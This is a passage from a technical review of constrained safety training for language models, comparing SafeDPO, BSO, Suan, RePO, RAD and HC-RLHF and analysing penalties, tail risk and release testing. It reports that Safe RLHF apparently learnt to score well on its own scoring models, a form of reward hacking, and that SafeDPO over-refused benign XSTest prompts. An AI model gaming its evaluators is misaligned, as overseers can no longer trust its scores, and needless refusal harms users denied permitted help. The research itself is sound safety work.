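The main experiments used a version of Alpaca-7B and about 27,000 training pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows results on the test prompts, scored by reward and cost models from the group that made the dataset. A helpfulness score of 0 matches the model before preference training, and 10 matches the model trained with DPO on helpfulness.

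| Training | Helpfulness | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness | 10.00 | 38.6% |
| The same, with a margin of 10 | 9.18 | 51.6% |
| DPO on helpfulness, without pairs that have an unsafe winner | 9.04 | 50.5% |
| The same, with a margin of 10 | 8.82 | 62.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness | 1.04 | 76.8% |
| The same, with a margin of 10 | 3.43 | 93.9% |
| SafeDPO, with a margin of 10 | 4.86 | 97.2% |

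Removing the bad examples is not enough, since half the responses are still harmful. The model also has to be trained on pairs in which the unsafe response is marked as the worse one. Kim and colleagues conclude that the reordering matters more than the margin, and SafeDPO reached a high rate of harmless responses without any margin. But ordinary DPO on harmlessness labels comes within about three points of SafeDPO's rate when it uses the same margin. SafeDPO's larger advantage over that version is in helpfulness, probably because it keeps the helpfulness label when both responses are safe.

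How SafeDPO compares with Safe RLHF depends on the judge. When Kim and colleagues judged responses with scoring models very similar to those that Safe RLHF trains against, Safe RLHF scored 10 for helpfulness and SafeDPO scored 1.3. With other judges, Safe RLHF lost most of that lead. They read this as a sign that Safe RLHF had learnt to score well on its own scoring models.

Five people also rated two responses from each model to each of 100 prompts. They marked 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses as safe, 93.2% of Safe RLHF's and 43% of the starting model's. They found about half the responses from SafeDPO and Safe RLHF helpful, compared with 87% for the starting model. The raters were told to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, which may explain why they favoured the starting model and the automated judges did not. With 200 responses per model, the gap between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF is far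 too small to show that either is better.

SafeDPO's weakness on XSTest was that it refused more benign prompts than Safe RLHF or SACPO, which trains on helpfulness and then on safety. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 benign ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing someone in a video game. All of SafeDPO's responses to the unsafe prompts were harmless, compared with 84.5% for Safe RLHF and 86% for SACPO. But SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of the benign prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 3.2% and SACPO 2.4%.

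Kim and colleagues attribute these refusals to the strictness of the ban. In the exact solution, though, banning unsafe responses does not favour refusals over safe answers. In the example, C is still twice as likely as D. An answer about a video game is safe, so the ban does not exclude it. The extra refusals more likely come from how a real network learns.

### The ratio behind the loss

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, reach the same loss by another route, starting from a finite penalty. For any two responses a and b to the same prompt:

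1. Divide π_M(a | x) by π_M(b | x). The normalising sum cancels and leaves the reference ratio multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β) and exp(−M(s(a) − s(b))/β).
2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that annotators find a more helpful than b.
3. Substitute those odds for the rewards.

The result is

π_M(a | x)/π_M(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x)] · [P(a beats b)/P(b beats a)]^(1/β) · exp(−M(s(a) − s(b))/β).

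In the four-response example, annotators prefer A to C with odds of 3 to 1. With M = 5, the formula makes A about 2% as likely as C (3·exp(−5) ≈ 0.02), which agrees with the ratios above.

The three factors come from the reference policy, the helpfulness labels and the safety labels, so the expression contains no reward. Training can then fit the model's ratios to the right-hand side. Nguyen and colleagues measure the mismatch with Bregman divergences, a family of distance-like measures, each built from a convex function. π_M minimises every divergence in the family if the network is flexible enough and the data cover every response.

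For a pair with winner y_w and loser y_l, let R = exp(−(u + M(s_w − s_l))). One choice of convex function, the logistic one, gives the loss

log(1 + R) = −log σ(u + M(s_w − s_l)).

With M = Δ, this is SafeDPO's formula. Kim and colleagues had added the margin as a practical aid, but Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it follows from the penalised reward.

The algebra is correct for the original labels, before any pair has been reversed. In the earlier example of A and C, with M = 5, A wins three comparisons in four on those labels, and the loss is lowest when A is 2% as likely as C. MODPO uses this loss, with the safety label as the cost. After the reordering, C wins every time, and the loss keeps falling as A becomes rarer, whether M is 5 or 50. The penalty then no longer determines how much unsafe output the optimum allows and affects only the strength of each training update.

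Nguyen and colleagues explain that a very large penalty M makes the factor exp(−M(s_w − s_l)) explode or vanish, which destabilises the gradients. Their practical method, Bregman Safety Optimization (BSO), therefore reverses and drops pairs as SafeDPO does, and keeps a moderate M in the loss. It also replaces the logistic function with one that puts more weight on pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. They report that BSO was safer and more helpful than SafeDPO on two small models, Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (3 billion).

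To test the penalty, they trained the smaller model with M set to 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50. Low values left the model helpful but barely improved its safety. The best balance came at 30, where the model was slightly more harmless than the one trained with SafeDPO. From 40 upwards, reward was lower and harmlessness did not improve.

### Why training departs from the theory

In the exact solution, a larger penalty can only reduce the share of unsafe responses, and it never changes the relative probabilities of the safe ones. So the decline at penalties of 40 and above must come from training.

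This is partly because the pairs compete for influence over the same parameters. Kim and colleagues show that, with a large margin, a pair with one safe and one unsafe response keeps nearly its full gradient weight throughout training. At their settings of β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the weight drops to half only once training has multiplied the odds of the safe response over the unsafe one by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. Comparisons between two safe responses, which teach the model to be helpful, lose weight much sooner. Kim and colleagues found that a margin of 50 reduced helpfulness, and they recommend values up to 10.

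BSO's weighting makes the imbalance far greater. By its formula, with M = 30 and the best setting of the weighting function, a pair with one unsafe response has about 2 × 10¹⁵ times the weight of a pair with two safe ones at the start of training. At M = 50, the factor is above 10²⁵. Clipping or rescaling the gradients would reduce the imbalance, but factors this large may explain why the method is sensitive to M.

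The loss also depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and training can widen that gap by making both less likely, as long as the unsafe one falls further. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the safe response by 20 and that of the unsafe one by 50. With β = 0.1 and no margin, the loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.05, although the safe response has become almost 500 million times less likely. This effect is called likelihood displacement, and the lost probability goes to other text, which may be a refusal or something of poor quality.

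Cherednichenko and Klypa (*Suan*, September 2026) looked for both problems. They fine-tuned eight open base models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with DPO, with SafeDPO, with IPO (a variant that aims for a fixed gap between the two responses) and with their own method, Suan. The tests covered harmful requests, benign requests that sound harmful, and general quality.

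DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest methods, but they refused more benign requests and gave lower-quality answers. IPO rarely refused benign requests but improved safety only slightly. On Gemma 2, training with either DPO or SafeDPO sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses. Changing β in either method did not reliably control how far the model moved from its reference policy. This fits the earlier finding by Azar and colleagues that DPO's KL penalty stops working when one response always wins, a condition that SafeDPO's reordering creates.

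Suan adds a separate charge for each response in the pair,

log cosh(½ log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))),

which is zero when the model agrees with the reference policy and grows if the response becomes either more or less likely. The model can no longer widen the gap for free by making both responses rarer. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, Suan came close to DPO on safety and did better on refusals and quality. It gives up the strict ban to achieve this, because the charge stops the gap at a finite size and unsafe responses keep some probability.

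The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings but used the published defaults for the rival methods. They also trained compressed models through small add-on sets of parameters, with a learning rate of 0.0002 for one pass over the data. Kim and colleagues used 0.000001 for three passes. Unsuitable settings may therefore explain part of the damage under SafeDPO, although Kim and colleagues' own XSTest results show the same tendency to refuse.

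Wrong labels are another reason to be cautious about very large penalties. Annotators sometimes disagree about whether an answer is safe, as they did for BeaverTails. If a useful answer is wrongly labelled as unsafe, a finite penalty makes it less likely, while an infinite penalty rules it out.

### Several safety labels

A single "unsafe" label applies when a response breaks at least one of the separate criteria, so it is the logical OR of the individual violations. If the developer tolerates no violation of any kind, combining the criteria into one label loses nothing in theory, because the developer only needs to know whether a response meets all of them.

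However, no trained network gives unsafe text a probability of exactly zero, so it matters which harms remain. In the example, A breaks criterion 1 and B breaks criterion 2. Both are labelled "unsafe", so SafeDPO drops the pair. Training lowers the probability of both through their comparisons with C and D, but the data doesn't control which ends up more common. Most developers would care which it is if, for example, A reveals someone's address and B explains how to make a weapon.

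A version with one penalty per criterion is easy to derive. It is this reference's own extension of Nguyen and colleagues' argument, and it has no experiments behind it. Let sᵢ(y) be 1 if response y breaks criterion i and 0 otherwise, and let Mᵢ be the penalty for doing so. The reward becomes r(y) − M₁s₁(y) − … − Mₙsₙ(y). Dividing the probabilities of two responses as before gives

π_M(a | x)/π_M(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x)/π_ref(b | x)] · [P(a beats b)/P(b beats a)]^(1/β) · exp(−Σ Mᵢ(sᵢ(a) − sᵢ(b))/β),

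with the sum taken over the criteria. The matching loss on the original helpfulness labels is

−log σ(u + Σ Mᵢ(sᵢ(y_w) − sᵢ(y_l))).

The pair A and B now stays in the data. The reference policy gives both the same probability, and annotators prefer A with odds of 2 to 1, so A is 2·exp(M₂ − M₁) times as likely as B.

| Penalties M₁ and M₂ | A (breaks criterion 1) | B (breaks criterion 2) | C (safe) | D (refusal) |
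|---|---|---|---|---|
| ln 16 and ln 8 | 10% | 10% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 1.3% | 0.66% | 65.3% | 32.7% |
| 5 and 10 | 1.3% | 0.004% | 65.8% | 32.9% |
| 10 and 5 | 0.009% | 0.67% | 66.2% | 33.1% |
| Both infinite | 0% | 0% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

The first row uses the Lagrange multipliers for a 10% limit on each criterion, so the same loss also covers limits on averages if the developer knows the right multipliers. In the next three rows, the model gives a safe answer almost equally often, but the rows differ in which violation remains.

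The penalties therefore rank one harm against another. With penalties of 10 and 5, breaking criterion 1 lowers the reward by 5 units more than breaking criterion 2, so a response that breaks criterion 1 must be 5 units more helpful to score the same. Equal penalties aren't neutral either, because A is then twice as common as B just for being more helpful. The penalties also add up, so two violations at 5 each count the same as one at 10, and two labels for nearly the same harm penalise it twice.

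Taking both penalties to infinity doesn't avoid the ranking. If the penalties stay equal as they grow, the probabilities of A and B both approach zero, but A remains twice as likely as B. If M₁ is always double M₂, the ratio of A's probability to B's also approaches zero. Both cases have the same limiting policy, but a real training run stops before reaching it.

A developer has to judge which harm is worse only for pairs such as A and B, where each response breaks a criterion that the other meets. If one response breaks only criterion 1 and another breaks both, the first is safer for any positive penalties. SafeDPO drops this pair too, although a developer with separate labels could keep it, reversing the preference if it favours the less safe response.

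### Margins by category and limits by training example

Choosing the penalties by hand brings back the problem of guessing weights. In *Cat-DPO* (April 2026), Yang, Nian and colleagues propose treating each harm category as a separate constraint, with its own safety margin that adapts during training. They argue that most preference methods reduce safety to a single scalar and apply it uniformly to every pair, which can produce a model that looks safe on average but remains relatively unsafe in a few categories.

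Separate margins for each category can put more pressure on a category that lags behind without increasing the margin everywhere, much as separate multipliers do. The developer still has to choose the categories, and using one margin for a whole category treats its easy and hard cases alike.

Hounie and colleagues set a minimum for how often the model must refuse each harmful prompt, and attach a multiplier to each training example. They keep the model as close as possible to a helpful but unsafe model while meeting those minimums. If the current model refuses one harmful prompt too rarely, only the multiplier for that prompt rises. With a limit on the average, all the prompts would share a single multiplier.

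Hounie and colleagues also add a penalty on the square of the excess to the usual linear penalty. This helps when a finite network can't represent mixtures of policies. In the earlier example of the bold, moderate and cautious policies, no linear penalty selected the moderate one, but a penalty of 10 times the squared excess over the 10% limit does. The bold policy exceeds the limit by 0.3, so its score falls by 0.9 to 0.1, while the moderate and cautious policies keep their scores of 0.5 and 0.4.

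Some limits may be impossible to meet, perhaps because the example is very hard or its label is wrong. A relaxed version of the method allows the limit to be loosened on individual examples, with a penalty that grows with the square of the amount. This discourages large exceptions and keeps one bad example from dominating training.

The safety experiment started from a Llama model with 7 billion parameters and used 12,000 examples from BeaverTails. Over the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 0.09 with a limit on each example, compared with 0.31 with a limit on the average and 0.32 with a fixed penalty. The model trained with a limit on each example also stayed closer to the helpful model. It refused every harmful test prompt, and its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5%, compared with 9% for the other methods at the same refusal rate.

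On prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a cost model judged 96% of this model's responses harmless. With the relaxed version, the figure was 77% or 60%, depending on how small the penalty for exceptions was. For SafeDPO it was only 45% with a margin of 5 and 47% with a margin of 10, and results varied greatly between runs. Kim and colleagues had reported 97% for SafeDPO with the same cost model and test prompts, but with a different starting model and training set-up. Neither paper settles which method is safer, because the discrepancy between their SafeDPO results is so large.

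The two methods also define safety differently. Hounie and colleagues train the model to refuse harmful requests by controlling how likely it is to refuse, while SafeDPO can learn from any safe response that annotators found helpful. Hounie and colleagues' method has no multipliers for new prompts, so the evidence that its limits carry over to them is experimental.

A separate experiment on calling external tools shows that the approach can handle several limits at once. For each request, the model had to answer directly, ask a question, report that no suitable tool was available or call a tool. The limits set a minimum probability for the correct choice and a maximum for each of the three wrong ones. With this approach, the average violation in the worst 5% of cases was 9.4, compared with 18 for a model trained with limits on the average. The two models did about equally well on the main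 objective.

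## When a limit on the average hides violations

Most constrained methods limit an average over prompts and responses instead of banning violations outright. A model can meet such a limit while nearly all its violations fall on a few prompts. If two prompts are equally common and the model breaks a criterion 19% of the time on one and 1% of the time on the other, the average is 10%. A 10% limit would also allow a model to fail every time on a topic that makes up a tenth of its prompts, if it never failed on the rest.

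Even the best policy under a limit on the average can exceed that limit on some prompts. With a yes-or-no cost, a multiplier λ divides the odds of a violation by exp(λ/β) on every prompt. Suppose the model trained without limits breaks the criterion 70% of the time on the first prompt and 9% on the second. With β = 1 and λ = ln 10, the odds fall tenfold on both, giving violation rates of about 19% and 1%. This is the best policy under a 10% limit on the average because it allows more violations where avoiding them would lower the objective most.

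Violations can add up across criteria too. If a model breaks each of ten criteria in 1% of its responses, the share of responses that break at least one lies between 1% and 10%. It is 1% if the same responses break all ten, 10% if no response breaks more than one, and 9.6% if the violations are independent. A developer can limit this combined rate directly by adding a cost function that is 1 whenever a response breaks any criterion. Otherwise, the developer has to limit violations of each criterion to 0.1% to guarantee a combined rate of at most 1%.

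### Mean cost, probability and the tail

A graded cost hides more than a yes-or-no one. Suppose costs above zero are unsafe and three models have the following costs.

| Model | Costs of its responses | Mean cost | Probability of a violation | Mean cost of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many mild violations | −2 (80%) or 3 (20%) | −1 | 20% | 3 |
| Some serious violations | −2 (90%) or 8 (10%) | −1 | 10% | 8 |
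| Rare extreme violations | −2 (99%) or 98 (1%) | −1 | 1% | 18 |

A limit on the mean cost does not distinguish between the three models. The last model does best under a limit on the probability of a violation, and the first does best under a limit on the worst 5%.

The last column is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure that comes from finance. For a share α of the worst responses, it equals

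CVaR_α(C) = the minimum over η of η + E[max(C − η, 0)]/α,

where the best η is the cost at which the worst share begins. For the model with rare extreme violations, η = −2 gives −2 + (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 18.

Some of these limits are easier to enforce with Lagrange multipliers than others. A limit on the mean cost is linear in the policy, as Chittepu and colleagues note in deriving LARA. A limit on the probability of a violation is also linear, because that probability is the mean of a cost that is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The dual function and everything built on it therefore apply to probability limits without change.

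A tail limit is not linear, so mixing two policies that meet it can produce one that doesn't. This can't happen under a limit on the mean or on the probability. Suppose the average cost of the worst 5% of responses must not exceed 1. One policy always has a cost of 1, and another has a cost of 0 in 97.5% of responses and 2 in the rest, so both just meet the limit. If a coin toss decides which policy answers each prompt, the worst 5% consists of 1.25% with a cost of 2 and 3.75% with a cost of 1, for an average of 1.25.

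For any fixed η, though, the formula contains only an ordinary average, so a developer can enforce a tail limit by searching over η as well as the multipliers. In tasks with many steps, the agent also has to keep track of its cost so far. The estimates are noisier because few responses contribute to them. In a batch of 128, the worst 5% is about six responses.

It also matters whether the tail covers all prompts together or each prompt separately. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model whose users can choose α when they use it. The objective takes the worst share of responses to each prompt, scored by reward minus the KL penalty, and then averages over prompts. This penalises a model that occasionally answers a prompt badly, but a prompt with a terrible tail can still have little effect on the average if many others have good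 ones. Pooling all the responses first would put most of that prompt's bad answers into the tail.

### Stopping safe responses from offsetting unsafe ones

In the earlier example from Peng and colleagues, a response with a cost of −10 offset one with a cost of 5. They call this "safety compensation". Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), prevents it by replacing each cost c with max(c, 0). The average rectified cost can be zero only if no response is unsafe.

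In each round, RePO works as follows.

1. Sample a batch of responses and sort them into safe and unsafe.
2. Train on the safe responses for helpfulness alone.
3. Train on the unsafe responses for helpfulness minus λ times the cost, divided by 1 + λ as in Safe RLHF.
4. Raise λ in proportion to the average rectified cost of the batch.

The penalty λ never falls, because a rectified cost is never negative. Peng and colleagues cap it so that it doesn't grow too large. At any finite λ, small violations can still trade off against large ones, since fifty responses with a cost of 0.1 count the same as one with a cost of 5.

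With several criteria, a developer would have to rectify each cost before adding the costs together. Suppose a response has a privacy cost of −6 and a self-harm cost of 5. The sum is −1, which rectifies to zero and hides the self-harm violation. Rectifying first gives 5. Peng and colleagues used only one cost, so this problem did not arise in their experiments.

The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF, which limits the average cost to zero.

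| Model | Mean cost | Safe, according to the cost model | Safe, according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B, RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), before training | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2, Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2, RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

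Safe RLHF brought the mean cost of Llama 3.2's responses well below zero, yet the same cost model classified almost a quarter of them as unsafe. In separate training runs on Alpaca-7B, about a third of each batch was still unsafe at the end under the limit on average cost, compared with only a few responses under RePO.

This is good evidence that safety compensation happens in practice, but weaker evidence about how much rectification helps. For Alpaca-7B, the Safe RLHF model was one Dai and colleagues had already released, and for Llama 3.2, RePO used a learning rate two and a half times as high. The two safety columns also differ in their prompts as well as their judges, because most of the prompts in the GPT-4o evaluation came from other datasets.

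### Comparing whole cost distributions

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares all of the trained model's costs with those of the reference model. This is like taking 100 costs from each model, sorting them from lowest to highest and comparing them position by position. If the trained model's cost is no higher at any position, the trained model is no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given level of harm. This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance, and the paper's method is called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD).

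RAD measures how much lower the trained model's cost is than the reference model's at each position, counts zero where it is higher, and requires the average to reach a target κ. This doesn't enforce dominance directly, so a model can meet the target and still have a worse tail. Suppose the reference model always has a cost of 0, while the trained model has a cost of −20 in 90% of responses and 50 in the other 10%. The average is then 0.9 × 20 = 18, which exceeds the target of 10 used in the experiments, even though a tenth of the responses have become much more harmful. The researchers acknowledge that the measure doesn't certify dominance by itself, but say that the gaps where the trained model's cost is higher typically shrink towards zero as training converges.

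A developer can also give some positions more weight than others. If no position gets worse, equal weights guarantee that the mean cost falls by at least κ, and putting all the weight on the worst positions guarantees the same for CVaR. Weights that rise smoothly towards the worst positions are between these two extremes.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, trained on BeaverTails three times with each of seven weightings. The table shows three of the weightings. The last column gives GPT-4o-mini's judgements of which model's response was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training.

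| Training | Safe responses, according to the cost model | Wins and losses against Safe RLHF on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 55% | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% and 40% |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | 29% and 25% |
| RAD, exponentially rising weights | 96% | 28% and 20% |

RAD with CVaR weights had a better tail than Safe RLHF, but it had a higher mean cost and scored lower on helpfulness under the reward model. A developer choosing by mean cost would have picked Safe RLHF despite its worse tail. On HarmBench, the CVaR version's small lead was within the variation between runs, while the lead for exponential weights was clearer. RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so any advantage seems to come from emphasising the tail rather than from comparing distributions.

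### Cost models that underestimate the tail

Every method that uses the size of a cost depends on the cost model getting that size right. Comparison labels can show that a catastrophic response is worse than a bad one, but they provide little information about how much worse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, annotators pick the less harmful response 99.3% of the time when the costs differ by 5, and practically always when they differ by 50.

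*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) found that trained agents break their limits when the learned cost model underestimates the mean cost. True costs in safety problems often have a heavy tail because one failure leads to others, as when a robot hits an obstacle and ends up where it is likely to hit more. Cost models fitted to comparisons tended to produce roughly symmetric distributions, which put the mean too low, so training stops reducing the cost too early.

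In simulated robotics, the researchers knew the true costs and could measure the effect on three navigation tasks.

| Task | Limit on true cost | Standard cost model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push an object | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Press a button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

The remedy, a "dead zone", changes the part of the loss that uses safety labels. For an unsafe example, the standard loss pushes the estimated cost ĉ above zero, while the new loss, −log σ(ĉ − δ), pushes it above δ. This raises the estimated cost of every unsafe example, but not necessarily by the right amount. In the tests, δ = 1 worked best, δ = 0.1 did too little and δ = 2 made the agents too cautious. The full method also changed other parts of training, so the dead zone may not explain all of the improvement.

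The evidence for language models is thin. Li and colleagues ran one preliminary test on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and their method had a harmlessness win rate of 82.1%, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. Nobody knows the true cost of a piece of text, so the test couldn't show whether the standard cost model had underestimated it. The cascade of failures is also less relevant to a single answer than to a robot or an agent working through a long task.

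Bradley–Terry training can also err in the other direction, by producing false alarms. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a simulation in which this training moved 27 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, even though the judge was truthful. The false alarms arose where those outcomes were hazards.

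A limit on the probability of a violation is less sensitive to these errors than a limit on the mean or the tail. The cost model only has to put each response on the correct side of zero, so a catastrophe scored at 5 instead of 50 still counts as one violation.

### Testing a model before accepting it

A developer can also test a model after training and refuse to release it if it fails. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) includes such a test in its method, HC-RLHF.

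1. Set aside some prompts for the test.
2. Train on the rest with a stricter limit than the real one. The mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation must stay within the limit, which makes the model more likely to pass later.
3. Generate a response to each reserved prompt and calculate an upper confidence bound on the mean cost. For m responses it is the sample mean plus t·s/√m, where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution.
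4. Accept the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If the method's assumptions hold, the probability of accepting a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the developer chooses.

The guarantee covers only the mean. Suppose 4,000 test responses have a mean cost of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. With δ = 0.1, the upper bound on the mean is about −0.8, so the model passes a limit of zero. But if the costs follow a normal distribution, 46% of the responses are unsafe.

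The test also assumes that the sample mean is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation if rare responses have enormous costs. A type of response that occurs once in 10,000 would be absent from about two thirds of samples of 4,000 responses. In those samples, both the mean and the standard deviation would be too low. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't assume normality, but it requires a known maximum cost.

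In 30 trials with Qwen2-1.5B and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the trials were independent, this is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Every candidate passed the test, however, so the trials show that the stricter training limit worked, but they don't show that the test catches bad models. With Llama 3.2, the researchers trained once at each limit of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF met all five limits, while Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12.

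### How many responses a test needs

Testing the probability of a violation takes simpler arithmetic and no assumption about the distribution of costs. If a model's true violation rate is 1% or more, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent responses is at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 299. A developer who checks 299 responses and finds no violations can claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. If the test allows one violation, it needs 473 responses. With no violations allowed, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 2,995 responses, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000.

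A model's violation rate has to be well below the limit for it to pass the test reliably. A model with a true violation rate of 0.5% produces 299 responses without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% still fails about one test in four.

Suppose the developer certifies ten criteria separately and wants at most a 5% chance that any of the certificates is false. By the union bound, the chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so it is enough to limit each test's chance of error to 0.5%. That takes 528 responses for each criterion. The same 528 can be used for all ten if someone checks every response against every criterion, because the union bound doesn't require the tests to be independent. If each criterion needs its own prompts, the total is 5,280.

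The developer needs fewer responses if the only decision is whether to release the model, and release requires passing all ten tests. A model that breaks a limit must then pass the test for that criterion to be released, and with 299 responses the chance of that is at most 5%. If the ten tests share the same 299 responses and none contains a violation of any kind, the combined violation rate is also below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing separately that each of the ten rates is below 1% doesn't establish this, because ten rates just below 1% can add up to almost 10%.

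Repeated attempts weaken all of these figures. If a developer tests ten unsafe models, each with a violation rate of exactly 1%, on fresh sets of 299 responses, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same test prompts is worse, because the developer may adjust the training to suit them.

### What a passed test leaves open

The test, like the limit it checks, can miss a high failure rate on a rare topic. Suppose a model fails a third of the time on a topic that accounts for 1% of prompts. Its overall rate is about 0.3%, so a certificate for a rate below 1% would be correct, but only about three of the 299 prompts would concern that topic. Certifying the topic separately takes another 299 responses on it.

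The test also applies only to prompts like the ones in the sample. Chittepu and colleagues state that HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes the same mix of prompts in training and in use. They note that this mix could change if harmful requests become more common or users rephrase them to avoid detection. The LARA paper warns of the same mismatch for the prompts used to set its multiplier.

Adversarial users are a harder case because they search for prompts on which the model fails. Even without a clever prompt, someone who can ask 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting a response that occurs 0.1% of the time. A limit on the average rate is therefore a poor guide to what such a person can obtain.

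Finally, a person or an automated judge has to check the test responses for violations. If the judge misses a fifth of violations at random, finding none in 299 responses shows only that the true rate is below 1.25%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 373 responses. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of harm, testing more responses won't reveal it. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would fail a perfectly safe model on the 299-response test 95% of the time. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports that automated safety judges differ widely in accuracy on BeaverTails, and that smaller models are often unreliable.

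## When a constrained problem reduces to a scalar one, and when it does not

A developer can test any model for violations, however it was trained. A proof that training will respect the limits needs more, usually the claim that the constrained problem reduces to a scalar one. That claim can mean any of four things:

1. Some scalar reward has the best policy within the limits among its optimal policies.
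2. Every optimal policy for that reward meets the limits.
3. The developer can find the reward without already knowing the policy.
4. A policy that is nearly optimal for the reward nearly meets the limits.

The existence of a suitable reward means little by itself. Without a KL penalty, a reward of zero for every response makes every policy optimal, including the desired one. With the penalty, any policy π* that gives some probability to every response the reference policy can give is the only optimum for the reward β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). Such a reward exists even if π* leaks private data in 99% of its answers, and the developer has to know π* before writing the reward down.

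### Without the KL penalty

If we remove the KL penalty from the four-response example and keep the 10% limits on A and B, the best policy gives A 10% of the time, B 10%, and C 80%, and it never refuses. Its average reward is 0.84.

Minimising the dual function gives multipliers of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41, and a minimum value of 0.84, which matches the constrained maximum. But once we subtract the penalties set by these multipliers, A, B and C all have a reward of ln 2, so every mixture of the three is optimal for the penalised reward. These mixtures include the policy we want, but also "always A", which breaks criterion 1 in every answer.

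Without the KL penalty, a policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the rewards of its responses. A policy that sometimes gives A and sometimes C can be optimal only if A and C share the highest reward, and then always giving A is optimal too. So if the best policy that satisfies the constraints has to mix violating responses with safe ones, no reward can make it the only optimum.

Nearly optimal policies can be just as bad. If we raise both multipliers by 0.001, "always C" becomes the only optimum, but "always A" falls short of it by just 0.001. A training error that small could therefore raise the violation rate from 0% to 100%.

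### A sequential example

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a task with many steps. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it can stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and as much of the rest as possible in R₀.

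The agent can solve this by tossing a fair coin at every step, so that it spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose the agent instead maximises a weighted sum, with a reward of 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each in R₁ and λ₂ for each in R₂.

| Weights | Optimal behaviour | Meets both requirements? |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Spend half the time in R₀ | No |
| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in R₁ | No |
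| λ₂ above 1 and above λ₁ | Stay in R₂ | No |
| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Only by luck |

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that this happens even though the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value. With the right multipliers, the constrained solution is always one of the scalar problem's optimal policies, but there may be others. In this example every policy is optimal for the scalar problem, so knowing the multipliers doesn't help us choose one.

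The problem is likely to be common. A standard result in reinforcement learning is that any single reward has an optimal policy that never randomises, while constrained problems often need one that does. In those cases, the right multipliers must give a single reward under which a policy that never randomises does exactly as well as the randomised policy the constraints require.

### Ranking policies instead of finding the best one

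Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, including the imperfect ones that training might produce, because training rarely finds the exact optimum in a complicated environment. They note that almost any task would be expressible if the reward only had to make one chosen policy optimal, at least when that policy doesn't randomise or depend on the past.

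It has been proved that a scalar reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of those objectives. Except in degenerate cases, this rules out ranking policies by strict priority among the objectives, by their worst score, or by how many thresholds they meet. It also rules out maximising one objective subject to a limit on another, unless the two objectives rank policies identically or the limit does not affect the ranking.

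The four-response example shows why expected reward can't represent a limit. Suppose a policy that always gives C begins to give A instead in a growing share of answers. Under a 10% limit, the policy improves until A's share reaches 10%, then ranks lower as the share grows further. Expected reward changes linearly with the share, so it can't rise and then fall.

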